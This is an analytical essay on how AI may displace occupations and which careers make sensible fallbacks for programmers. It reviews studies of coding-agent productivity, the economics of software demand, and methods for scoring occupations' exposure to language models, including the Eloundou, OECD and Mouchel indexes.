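| Do customers want a human? | Rarely | Rarely | Often | Rarely |
| Does the work need a body? | No | Rarely | Mostly | Almost entirely |

This evidence suggests that AI would displace programmers first, then paralegals, then nurses and finally electricians. By far the longest gap would be between paralegals and nurses. Nurses and electricians do most of their work with their hands, so displacing them would take many capable robots as well as capable software.

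It is much less certain whether programmers or paralegals would be displaced first. Code is easier to check, which suggests programmers would go first. But summarising a case file is a shorter and better-defined task than building a payments system, and Todd names the legal clerk as someone who does the straightforward analysis that AI should soon handle. Legal liability also does little to protect paralegals, because the lawyer signs the document and a firm could keep the lawyer while leaving paralegal vacancies unfilled. A programmer who retrained as a paralegal might gain two years of work, or might lose the new job before the old one would have gone.

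When nurses and electricians would lose their jobs depends on progress in robotics. Electricians would go last, because very little of their day happens on a screen, while nurses spend part of theirs typing notes, and AI can already take over some of that. In the short run, AI may create nursing jobs, since Todd suggests that nurses with AI assistance could take over some work that now needs a doctor.

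If robots become good and cheap, the order could reverse. A robot can practise wiring on a test rig and measure whether the circuit works, and few householders care who installed the socket, whereas a patient recovering from surgery may care a great deal who helps them to the bathroom. Whether electrical work or patient care is the better fallback therefore depends partly on how soon such robots arrive, and partly on whether patients would still insist on a human if the robot were much cheaper.

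## The case that most occupations would change and remain

The order in which AI displaces occupations matters only if it displaces them. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will mostly change occupations without displacing the people in them. They base this argument on software engineering, the occupation where AI has advanced furthest.

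### Deciding, executing and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor divide software work into *deciding*, *executing* and *delivering* layers. Suppose a bank wants to let customers freeze a lost card from their phones. Deciding includes settling whether a freeze also stops the monthly gym payment and who may lift it. Executing is designing and writing the program. Delivering consists of testing the program, fitting it into the bank's other systems, maintaining it, and taking responsibility if a thief can still use a frozen card.

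AI has compressed the executing layer, but that layer was often a modest part of the job. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2019 review in which developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding, depending on the study. The other two layers require somebody to understand the code, the business and its customers, which takes time even if an AI agent writes every line. Supervising the agent takes time too. In one collection of sessions that open-source developers volunteered, people kept only 44% of the code their agents produced. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the software engineer to become something like a crane operator, who does none of the lifting but has to control the load.

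They give different reasons why AI won't take over the outer layers. They agree that AI will make more and more of the decisions. But they argue that once any company can hand a decision to AI, making it well no longer gives a company an advantage, so people move up to harder decisions. They see no limit to this move, because software keeps getting more complex. They consider today's AI too unreliable to handle delivery unsupervised. Even if it became reliable, law and custom could still require people to stay accountable.

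That last point is partly a recommendation, since a society could choose cheaper software over human accountability. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that liability laws and industry-specific rules already require much of this accountability. Still, accountability doesn't necessarily take many people. One engineer can sign off the work of ten agents or ten thousand, though perhaps without reviewing it very carefully.

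### From programmers to other professions

The engineer in 2023 argued that if AI displaced programmers, it would soon displace other knowledge workers. Narayanan and Kapoor also link the two but draw the opposite conclusion. Nobody needs a licence to write most software, and few regulations slow down a company that wants AI to write it. If programmers keep their jobs anyway, professions with stronger legal protection, such as medicine and law, should be safer still.

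The two arguments are compatible, because programmers and other knowledge workers might either all lose their jobs or all keep them.

But Narayanan and Kapoor's inference works only for occupations that involve a good deal of deciding and delivering. A payroll clerk mostly applies rules that other people wrote, much as a programmer in the narrow sense carries out somebody else's design. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the number of programmers in this sense has been shrinking for years. So even if they are right about software engineers, one who retrained for payroll work could be moving to a less secure job.

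An occupation could survive and still be a poor fallback if AI takes over the work beginners learn from, because anyone who changes career starts the new one as a beginner. A reader commented under the essay that AI is taking over the executing layer, where junior engineers learn the trade. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that individual careers may be rocky even if overall demand for engineers is healthy.

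### What became of the extra code

If deciding and delivering are the bottlenecks, AI should increase the amount of code much more than the amount of finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang tested this on more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code.

The researchers dated each developer's first use of an AI tool from Microsoft's internal records and from traces that the tools leave in public projects. They matched each adopter with a developer who had been active on the same date a year earlier, because many developers from the same year might have been using AI privately. They then measured how output changed between the eleven weeks before adoption and weeks 21 to 30 after it.

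The three kinds of tools were autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which write and edit code while the developer watches; and autonomous agents, which work on a task alone and submit the result for review. The table gives output as a multiple of what it would have been without the tools.

| Output per developer | Interactive agents alone | All three kinds of tool |
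|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 8.4 | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Narayanan and Kapoor report an eightfold increase in code and 30% more releases, but those figures come from two different columns. Interactive agents alone increased code eightfold and releases by only 20%. The 30% increase in releases goes with a seventeenfold increase in code. Both correct pairings show a wider gap between code and releases than Narayanan and Kapoor report.

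Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by how poorly code substitutes for the human work that comes after it. Their measure is the *elasticity of substitution*, which is zero if two ingredients are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels, and rises as one can more easily replace the other. They estimate it at 0.25. In their model, if the code reaching a stage of production grows by a factor of *A* and human effort at that stage stays the same, the stage's output grows by a factor of

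(θ*A*⁻³ + 1 − θ)^(−1/3)

where θ is the percentage by which output initially rises for each 1% increase in code. If θ is 0.5, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%. An AI that wrote code instantly would then add very little to what a fairly good one had already achieved.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes the same bottleneck inside a company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests merged into its code.

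The GitHub study is good evidence that people were the bottleneck in 2025, but weaker evidence that they will remain so. It counts a release with ten new features the same as a release with one, so the finished software may have grown by more than 30%. It also covers only public projects and developers who adopted the tools by December 2025. Among early users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the effect on commits jumped when a better model came out in November 2025. Demirer and colleagues say the bottleneck may loosen if future models write code that needs less review or take over later stages.

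### Cheaper software and the number of programmers

Even if software always needs some people, it might not need many. The number depends partly on the *price elasticity* of demand for software, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. It also depends on how fully AI substitutes for programmers, which affects how much of their labour each program still requires.

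Suppose a country employs 1,000 programmers and AI halves the price of software. If AI is a weak substitute for programmers, each program might still take half as much of their labour as before. If it is a strong substitute, each program might take only a tenth as much, and most of the new price would pay for AI and computers.

| Price elasticity | Software sold, compared with before | Programmers needed if AI is a weak substitute | Programmers needed if AI is a strong substitute |
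|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 707 | 141 |
| 1 | 2 times | 1,000 | 200 |
| 2 | 4 times | 2,000 | 400 |

An elasticity above 1 creates jobs when substitution is weak, but when substitution is strong, the elasticity would have to be about 3.3 just to keep all 1,000 programmers employed.

Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction between tasks. A tool that automates only economists' expense reports gives them more time for economics, and might even increase demand for economists. Automatic telephone switching took over much more of operators' work, and demand for operators fell sharply.

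Narayanan and Kapoor think that demand for software is highly elastic and that AI is a weak substitute for software engineers, so they expect there may be more of them in future. They don't estimate the price elasticity, but they point out that the US had almost no programmers around 1950 and has millions today, even though programmers became much more productive. In farming, by contrast, machines eliminated most of the jobs, because people can only eat so much.

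This history probably makes demand for software look more elastic than it is. Companies bought more software partly because it got cheaper, but also because computers got cheaper and the internet arrived, which would have created work for programmers even if software prices hadn't fallen.

There is also some evidence against high elasticity. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps in four marketplaces had generally risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that consumer apps compete for a fairly fixed amount of attention, while businesses still have plenty of processes to automate. I find this plausible for business software, but the study didn't cover that part of the market.

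### Bank tellers, elevator operators and farmers

Bank tellers have experienced both weak and strong substitution. Cash machines spread through American banks from the 1970s and took over much of the routine cash handling. Each branch then needed fewer tellers, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the number of tellers held up for decades. If each branch needs a third fewer tellers, a bank has to open 50% more branches to employ the same number.

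People who tell this story to reassure workers often leave out that the number of tellers has fallen a long way since about 2010, as customers moved to banking online and on their phones and banks closed branches. Cash machines had taken over only part of the teller's job, but customers who could bank by phone no longer had a reason to visit a branch. Surviving one wave of automation therefore didn't guarantee that the job would survive the next. Still, someone who became a teller in 1980 could have done the job for most of a career, and a fallback doesn't need to last longer than that.

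James Bessen, an economist who popularised the teller example, examined the roughly 270 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census. He found that by 2010 only one, elevator operator, had disappeared largely because of automation, as Time reported. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this finding. Even that job went slowly, since the automatic elevator dates from 1900 but Americans needed another five decades to get comfortable with it, according to Fox News.

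The statistic is less reassuring than it sounds, because another 32 occupations disappeared when demand for them dried up and five when technology made them obsolete. Telegraph operator is one of those five, and it disappeared even though no machine had taken over the work of operating a telegraph.

The count also treats an occupation as surviving however few people still work in it. The number of self-employed and family farmworkers in the US fell 73%, from 7.6 million in 1950 to 2.06 million in 2000 (Quartz, 2026), but farming doesn't count as a loss because it still exists. Bessen's figure is good evidence that automation rarely abolishes an occupation, but it is little help in estimating how many people lose their jobs.

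### Anthropic's figures on its own work

Since Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay in June 2026, Anthropic has released figures that help test it. The company disclosed in its IPO filings that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026).

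These figures concern the executing layer, so they are broadly consistent with the essay. Research sped up far less than code output did. In August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from an earlier, eightfold rise in code that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. However, he assumed that the code was no worse or wordier than before, and some of his colleagues disagreed with him.

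Another of Anthropic's figures is harder to reconcile with the essay. The company estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), "led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously. To make the estimate, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader rated the level of automation.

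On one reading, people are left with fewer of the decisions. When Claude gets a high-level instruction, it chooses an approach, decides which experiment to run first and judges when a result is good enough. It seems to be getting better at these choices. Anthropic tested whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects, and its score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

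Some kinds of supervision are also mostly automated. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for a further check, and that only about 50 of those reach a human reviewer. But these monitors look for dangerous actions, so they don't replace the engineer who checks whether a program works.

The other interpretation is that people have moved up to harder decisions, as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. Somebody still gave Claude the high-level instruction and supervised the result. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and found that users made most of the planning decisions while Claude made most of the execution decisions. The Next Web also reported that human review of code had become the bottleneck at Anthropic, as one would expect if delivering software still depended on people.

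The 26% figure can't settle the matter, partly because Claude graded its own work and partly because Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is hard to refute. Whenever AI takes over a decision, they can say the important decisions are now the higher-level ones. The figure does suggest that AI is taking over lower-level decisions quickly, at least at a company whose staff are unusually good at directing it.

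For someone choosing a career, it matters more how many people will be needed to make the remaining decisions. If AI lets each engineer direct ten projects instead of one, a company needs ten times as many projects to keep all its engineers. An AI company with more ideas than staff might well find that many, but a payroll department would not find ten times as much work, because it has only so many payslips to produce.

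## How exposure to language and code models is scored

Arguments about which jobs AI threatens tend to rely on a few examples, such as payroll clerks and bank tellers, while exposure scores cover nearly every occupation by a single method. A programmer could use the scores to choose a fallback career by looking for occupations that score much lower than programming, but whether this works depends on what the scores measure.

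Much of this research builds on the method in *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which rates each task in O*NET by whether a language model could at least halve the time it takes a person. In the title, the first "GPT" is the kind of model behind ChatGPT, and the second is short for "general-purpose technology", one that spreads through the whole economy, as the steam engine did. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Mouchel and colleagues point out that economists were still using the scores in employment studies in 2026.

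### The halving test

The raters had to imagine a worker of average skill with a laptop and access to OpenAI's most powerful language model. The model could take in about 2,000 words at a time and knew nothing about the past year. They put each task in one of four classes:

- *E0, no exposure.* The model would not halve the time, or the quality would drop. Repairing faulty equipment is E0 because it takes hands.
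- *E1, direct exposure.* The model alone would at least halve the time at equal quality. Examples are translating a text, editing it, or writing code to instructions.
- *E2, integration-dependent exposure.* The model alone would not be enough, but a rater could easily imagine extra software that would be. Searching a company's own records is E2.
- *E3, exposure through images.* The time would fall substantially if the worker also had a system that could read and create images. Eloundou and colleagues merged this class with E2 in all their analyses.

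"Equal quality" means that whoever receives the work wouldn't notice or care that a model had helped. Eloundou and colleagues admit that the 50% threshold is somewhat arbitrary. They wanted a number that raters could apply easily, and they set it fairly high because they expected real savings to be smaller than the estimates. When they tried it themselves, the tasks that passed were mostly those where AI could do the core of the task or nearly all of it.

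An E2 label can mean that somebody needs to write a program, that a whole trade needs to change its habits, or that a professional has to stay involved. The raters' instructions label negotiating a contract E2 because a model could settle the dispute from a transcript of each side's position, though many people would have to agree to work that way. Prescribing antihistamines is also E2, even though a doctor still has to make the final decision.

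Eloundou and colleagues collected two sets of ratings. For the first, they labelled the plainly physical activities themselves, and contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI labelled most of the rest. The contractors knew language models well but had no special knowledge of most of the occupations. They mostly rated general activities without seeing which occupation each belonged to. O*NET lists "execute sales or other financial transactions" for both casino cashiers and online merchants, though the cashier hands over money in person.

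The second set of labels came from an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, which labelled each task together with its occupation. People and GPT-4 often disagreed about individual tasks, but their averages for whole occupations were fairly similar.

### From tasks to an occupation's score

To score an occupation, researchers turn each class into a number and take a weighted average:

score = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ

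Here *s* is 1 for a task with direct exposure, *d* for a task with integration-dependent exposure, and 0 for any other task. The weights *w* add up to 1. Researchers set *d* between 0 and 1, usually at 0.5.

Suppose a paralegal has five tasks, and the weights are shares of working time.

| Task | Class | Share of time | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting routine letters | E1 | 10% | 0.10 |
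| Summarising short documents | E1 | 10% | 0.10 |
| Searching the firm's case files | E2 | 50% | 0.50 × *d* |
| Interviewing witnesses | E0 | 20% | 0 |
| Delivering papers to the court | E0 | 10% | 0 |

The score is 0.20 if *d* is 0, 0.45 if *d* is one half and 0.70 if *d* is 1. The same paralegal's work can therefore look rather safe or heavily exposed, depending on the value of *d*.

Eloundou and colleagues report all three versions. With *d* at 0, the score counts only what the model could do by itself. With *d* at 1, it also counts software that nobody has built yet, as if the paralegal already had it. They prefer one half, because building and installing that software takes further investment. But one half is a convention, and Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can determine the right value, because *d* is how much credit we choose to give to savings that don't exist yet.

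A sensible value of *d* for choosing a career probably depends on how long the career has to last. A programmer who needs five years of income before retiring could use a low value, since much of the missing software may not reach employers in that time. A value close to 1 probably makes more sense for a 25-year-old.

A job's score also depends on how its tasks are weighted. Eloundou and colleagues had no figures for working time. In most analyses they gave the tasks that O*NET calls "core" twice the weight of "supplemental" ones, and in others they weighted all tasks equally. With equal weights, the paralegal would score 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60 for the three values of *d*. The lowest score is double its time-based equivalent, because writing a letter now counts as much as searching files, which takes up half the week. Eloundou and colleagues mention that barbers had reasonably high exposure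 scores, which they attribute to ignoring how important each task is to the job. Mouchel and colleagues instead estimate time shares from O*NET's surveys of how often workers do each task.

The boundary between the classes also moves as AI improves. In 2023, looking up current facts on the internet was E2, because the model needed extra software to do it. Mouchel and colleagues wrote instructions for 2026 in which the standard system can browse the web and use ordinary office programs, so the same task can now be E1. An occupation's score can therefore rise even if the occupation has not changed.

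### What the 2023 scores showed

With *d* at one half, Eloundou and colleagues estimated that about 80% of American workers were in occupations where at least 10% of tasks were exposed, and about 19% were in occupations where at least half were.

These percentages count an E2 task as half an exposed task, so an occupation made up entirely of E2 tasks would reach the 50% mark even though the model alone couldn't halve the time for any of them. By the human ratings, only 3% of workers had more than half of their tasks exposed to the model alone, but up to 49% had at least half exposed when tasks that need the imagined software counted in full. Counting those tasks in full also raised the share of all tasks exposed from about 15% to between 47% and 56%.

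Eloundou and colleagues also tested which skills go with exposure. They took O*NET's ratings of how important each skill is to an occupation and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. They estimated how an occupation's exposure score changes with the importance of one skill when the importance of the others stays the same. The table gives the difference in score between an occupation where the skill matters most and one where it matters least.

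| Skill | *d* = 0 | *d* = ½ | *d* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | +0.64 | +0.62 | +0.61 |
| Writing | +0.37 | +0.47 | +0.57 |
| Critical thinking | −0.26 | −0.20 | −0.13 |
| Science | −0.11 | −0.23 | −0.35 |

Of these four skills, programming has the strongest link with exposure, and the link hardly changes with *d*. The raters must have thought that the model alone explained nearly all the extra exposure in programming-heavy jobs. For writing, about a third of the effect appears only when software built on top of the model counts in full, so in 2023 some of the exposure of people who write for a living still depended on such software becoming available.

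Jobs that require critical thinking can score high despite the skill's negative figure, because some, such as law, also require a lot of writing. At *d* = ½, an occupation with the highest importance for both skills would score 0.27 higher than a similar one that needed neither. The figures also reflect what raters expected of language models in early 2023, and those for critical thinking and science are probably the most outdated.

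Occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree averaged 0.47 on the human ratings with *d* at one half, while those that people enter through an apprenticeship averaged 0.04. In 34 occupations, including stonemasons, motorcycle mechanics and power-line installers, neither people nor GPT-4 found any exposed tasks. This is decent evidence that language models threaten programmers much more than they threaten stonemasons, but it is much less useful to a programmer choosing between accounting and law.

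### Abilities and patents

Researchers have built exposure scores in several other ways, but mostly from the same data. *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026) reviewed 19 core studies, 16 of which used O*NET data. If O*NET leaves out something that makes an occupation hard to automate, most of the scores will leave it out too.

*How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2023) bases its exposure scores on human abilities instead of tasks. It uses ten applications of AI, such as translation, image recognition and strategy games, and 52 abilities, such as oral comprehension, inductive reasoning and arm-hand steadiness. In a survey, members of the public rated how closely each application relates to each ability. An ability's exposure is the sum of its ten ratings. An occupation's exposure is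 the average over its abilities, weighted by each ability's prevalence and importance in the job.

Suppose an occupation used only two abilities. Written comprehension has an exposure of 5 and a weight of 3, and arm-hand steadiness has an exposure of 1 and a weight of 1. The occupation's score is (5 × 3 + 1 × 1) / (3 + 1) = 4.

This method gives a reason why two occupations might be at risk together, since an AI that matched people at written comprehension would affect every job that relies on that skill. But it does little to separate the effects of different AI advances. When Felten and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of language models by setting the weight of the other nine applications to zero, the new scores had a correlation of 0.979 with the old ones, where 1 would mean a perfect match.

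The 52 abilities are also very general, and they don't include programming, which O*NET treats as a skill. No programming occupation appears in the top 20 of either version, although accountants and auditors rank eighth in the original and history teachers rank fourth in the language-model version. Felten and colleagues don't say whether exposure is good or bad for the worker. For example, a bot might replace telemarketers, who top the language-model list, or it might suggest better replies for them to use during a call.

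In a 2020 working paper, the economist Michael Webb compared the wording of AI patents with the wording of O*NET's tasks. If many AI patents mention classifying documents, for instance, an occupation whose tasks include classifying documents gets a high score. His scores correlate only weakly with those based on abilities, at 0.31 according to Schaal (2025), *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*.

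Webb scored exposure to robots, software and AI separately, which helps in judging whether occupations share a risk. If a warehouse worker scores high on robots and a bookkeeper high on software, that is some reason to expect different inventions to displace them. But a patent shows only that somebody thought an invention was worth protecting. The invention may never work well or reach a customer, and a company may keep its best methods secret instead of patenting them. The patents Webb used also predate ChatGPT.

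### Benchmarks and capability gaps

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre links occupations to *benchmarks*, standard tests used to compare AI systems. *Revisiting the occupational impact of AI in the generative AI era* (2026) connects 352 benchmarks to 14 cognitive abilities, those abilities to 108 work tasks, and the tasks to 127 groups of occupations. A test of answering questions about a text, for example, would count towards comprehension, then towards tasks such as reading reports, then towards every occupation that involves those tasks. One advantage is that a task can get a score even if nobody has built an AI product for it.

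The figures show that exposure rose exponentially in all occupations between 2008 and 2024, though high-skilled occupations remained more exposed than elementary ones. The surge in research was concentrated on abilities such as comprehension, logical reasoning and searching for information, which nearly every occupation uses to some extent.

This is the most direct support from any of these measures for the idea that knowledge jobs are at risk together. An important weakness is that the method weights benchmarks by how much research they attract. The Joint Research Centre's *Anticipating the impact of AI on occupations* (2025) describes it as a mapping between the amount of AI research and occupations. A benchmark may attract research because AI is doing well on it or because AI keeps failing it. And if exposure rises everywhere because all jobs involve some reading and reasoning, the rise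 doesn't show whether AI could take over the rest of any particular job.

*The OECD AI exposure measure*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), compares what an occupation requires with what current AI can do in nine domains. These include language, problem-solving, social interaction, vision and manipulation, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*. AI's shortfall is called the "capability gap", and a smaller gap means higher exposure. The gap is smallest for routine information processing and administrative work, and largest for jobs that require judgement in context, understanding of other people and responsibility.

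Two occupations can have the same total gap for different reasons. Suppose AI falls two levels short of a counsellor's job in social interaction, and two levels short of a plumber's in manipulation. Adding up the shortfalls would give both a gap of 2, but better conversation would not narrow the plumber's gap, which depends on better robot hands. According to the OECD paper, some occupations are more exposed to language and reasoning systems and others to robotics and machine vision. The nine separate comparisons are therefore more useful than the total for judging shared risk. If AI falls short of two occupations in the same domains by similar amounts, the same advance could plausibly close both gaps.

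Even then, employers might not act at the same time, or at all. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* reported that the gap has effectively closed for office and administrative support workers. But millions of them still work for American employers.

### Scores that include reasons

Two other methods try to record why a task is exposed. Schaal had language models score about 19,000 O*NET tasks on features that might make work easy or hard to automate in general, regardless of what AI can do now. These include how much digital data exists to learn from, how much the task depends on tacit knowledge, which people have but can't easily put into words, and how much people differ in how well they do it. The last feature is based on the idea that evolution had a very long time to perfect movement and perception, which almost everybody is good at,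 but very little time to perfect mathematics or coding, where people differ enormously and machines can compete more easily.

On this index, management, science and engineering occupations have the highest exposure, and maintenance, agriculture and construction have the lowest. Exposure for the same reasons is better evidence that two occupations share a risk than equal total scores are. But the evolutionary explanation is speculative. The scores correlate at 0.72 with those of Eloundou and colleagues, which Schaal takes as a sign that having AI rate tasks is a robust method. The correlation could also mean that language models share preconceptions about which jobs AI can do.

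*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) simulates a worker doing each task with the help of a chatbot. The simulation lists the steps, estimates how long each would take without AI, and records how much time the chatbot saves and what stops it from saving more. Apart from limits inherent in chatbots, such as having no body, the main obstacles were privacy rules and systems the chatbot couldn't access. The results are a language model's estimates rather than timings of real workers, but they give someone comparing two occupations more information than a single number would.

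### Why equal scores do not prove shared risk

A hypothetical copywriter spends 45% of the week writing (E1) and 55% meeting clients and attending photo shoots (E0). When *d* is one half, the copywriter has the same score as the paralegal in the earlier example.

| | *d* = 0 | *d* = ½ | *d* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paralegal | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Copywriter | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

A better language model could put copywriters out of work within months if agencies decided that its drafts no longer needed a writer. The paralegal's main task would stay the same until the law firm let an AI system search its confidential files. If the partners took six years to allow that, the paralegal would be affected about six years later than the copywriter, even though the two jobs have equal exposure scores. Retraining as a paralegal might then be a good plan for a copywriter.

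Changing *d* shows this difference, but it can't distinguish between two occupations whose tasks are all E2. When E2 tasks were counted in full, 86 occupations tied at the maximum score under GPT-4's ratings, including accountants, journalists, legal secretaries and clinical data managers. AI can't take over an accountant's work without access to clients' books, or a clinical data manager's without access to patients' records. Different people grant that access under different rules, and the score doesn't show who will grant it first.

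The halving test also counts a task as 1 whether AI saves 50% of the time or 95%. If AI went from saving 50% to saving 95% in one occupation but not in another, the task would need only a tenth as much labour as before in the first occupation, but both scores would stay the same.

Exposure scores also don't measure how easily AI companies can train a model to do a whole task unaided. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink compared their index of what AI could learn through practice with the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues. With *d* at one half, the correlation across all tasks was 0.91, mostly because both measures give low scores to physical work. When they left out tasks that need a body, the correlation fell to 0.38, and with *d* at 1 it was practically zero.

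This matters for choosing between desk jobs, which involve few of the physical tasks that produced most of the agreement. Chief executives rank high on exposure but low on what AI could practise, because running a company is hard to simulate and the result is hard to score. Air traffic controllers and power plant operators are the other way round, because they work with little text but their systems give quick feedback that a computer can check. A programmer who picked one of these two occupations for its low exposure score could be choosing work that AI companies would find relatively easy to train AI for, although safety rules might delay the use of AI there.

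Even a perfect measure of each occupation's own risk wouldn't show how likely two occupations are to be displaced together. Suppose a score of 0.5 meant a 50% chance of displacement within ten years, which it doesn't, and two occupations both had that score. The chance of losing both would be 50% if the same events displaced both, 25% if the two displacements were independent, and zero if displacement of one ruled out displacement of the other. It could also be anywhere in between.

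For the same reason, unequal scores don't prove that two occupations face separate risks. A project manager who spends the week in meetings may score far below the programmers on the same project, but an AI that could run the whole project would threaten all their jobs at once.

Repeated measurement would be more informative. Mouchel and colleagues designed their index so that anyone can re-run it as AI improves and compare two editions task by task. If programmers' and accountants' scores repeatedly jumped with the same new models, that would be evidence that the same advances expose both. If their scores jumped in different years, a programmer would have more reason to think that the risk to accounting is separate from the risk to programming.

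## How many jobs count as exposed, and how far the measures agree

A single set of ratings can produce both a large and a small count of workers in exposed occupations, as Mouchel and colleagues showed in the published results of their index. News reports about AI and jobs often give such a count. A programmer might take a large one as a sign that no office job is safe, or a small one as a sign that a good fallback exists.

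### From 5.5 million workers to 74 million

The study used seven openly available language models to rate 18,796 occupation-task pairs from O*NET. Each model received up to five relevant passages from news articles and research abstracts, along with O*NET survey results on working conditions, such as how often people in the occupation talk face to face. The model then split the task into two to five parts and based its rating on the parts that took up most of the time.

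Mouchel and colleagues combined the seven ratings into two indexes. The uncalibrated index is a plain average, while the calibrated index is an average weighted so that the scores match records of what people use Claude for as closely as possible.

The table gives the number of US workers, in millions, in occupations that score above 0.5. As before, *d* is the weight on integration-dependent exposure. The 2023 ratings are the ones Eloundou and colleagues obtained from GPT-4.

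| *d* | 2023 ratings | New index, uncalibrated | New index, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

By the 2023 ratings, about 4% of workers are in occupations above the cut-off if *d* is 0, and about 57% if it is 1, although only *d* differs between the two counts. The cut-off makes the count especially sensitive to *d*, because an occupation made up entirely of integration-dependent tasks just misses it when *d* is one half and passes it at any higher value.

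The new index varies less because its raters put only 12% to 24% of tasks, depending on the model, in the class that *d* affects, compared with 41% in 2023. But six of the seven models found more direct exposure than GPT-4 had. So the new index counts more workers than the old ratings if *d* is 0 and fewer if *d* is 1. Neither comparison shows how much AI improved in between, because the instructions and raters also changed.

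Calibration mostly lowers the scores here, which doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. Only 7.6% of the tasks had any recorded use that counted, so the best fit gave just over half of the total weight to the model with the lowest scores, and two other models received none. Mouchel and colleagues recommend the uncalibrated version for estimating what AI can do. Even that version may be too low, because all seven models are fairly small and were used to judge what much larger ones can do.

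The number of workers above 0.5 on the plain average rose from 39 million to 69 million when the same seven models rated the tasks without the passages, the survey results or the instruction to split up the task. All these counts use employment figures from May 2021, so they don't reflect any jobs that AI has created or destroyed since.

### Which occupations moved

With *d* set to one half, paralegals score 0.86 on the calibrated index, up from 0.53 in 2023, and market research analysts score 0.89, up from 0.50. The score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21, and the score for general paediatricians fell from 0.48 to 0.05.

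The rule about the longest part of a task probably explains much of the paediatricians' fall. If a paediatrician spends fifteen minutes of a check-up examining the child and five writing notes, an AI that wrote the notes instantly would save only a quarter of the time, so the check-up counts as unexposed.

The court reporters' low score is less reassuring. They take down hearings word for word, and AI can't halve the time they spend in the room because it can't make a hearing shorter. But a court could replace the reporter with a microphone and transcription software, so a job can score low on the halving test and still disappear.

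Only two of the 22 major occupational groups score higher on the calibrated index than they did in 2023. Legal occupations rose from 0.49 to 0.60, and business and financial occupations rose from 0.52 to 0.55. Programmers looking for a fallback in office work tend to consider these groups, so the increases give some support to the view that the usual fallbacks share the risk. But part of the shift comes from the method. The passages came largely from business and technology publications, which report on AI in offices much more than in clinics or workshops, and calibration to Claude's users pushed the scores in the same direction.

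Exposure also rises steeply with pay. The best-paid fifth of workers average 0.49 on the uncalibrated index and 0.42 on the calibrated one, while the lowest-paid fifth average 0.13 and 0.09. Most fallback careers that pay about as well as programming are therefore exposed.

The most exposed occupations are not the best paid, however. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) compared the wages of 767 occupations with their scores for exposure to language models. Median pay rose with exposure until the score reached 0.4 to 0.5, then fell. A programmer who moved into one of the most exposed occupations could easily take a pay cut without becoming any safer from displacement.

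### Asking a different model

In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave three leading models the 2023 instructions and identical O*NET tasks. Only the raters changed, whereas Mouchel and colleagues also changed the instructions. The highest average exposure score was 3.6 times the lowest. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink report that the models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, with averages from 0.14 to 0.51.

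The models agreed on as few as 57% of the task labels, which is worse than it sounds because raters often agree by chance. Two raters who each assigned 60% of tasks to one class and 20% to each of two others at random would agree on 44% of them on average.

Economists use such scores to estimate AI's effect on employment, and Yin and colleagues found that the choice of rater could change the result. Their estimate for American counties was negative and statistically significant with one rater, but positive and too small to distinguish from chance with another.

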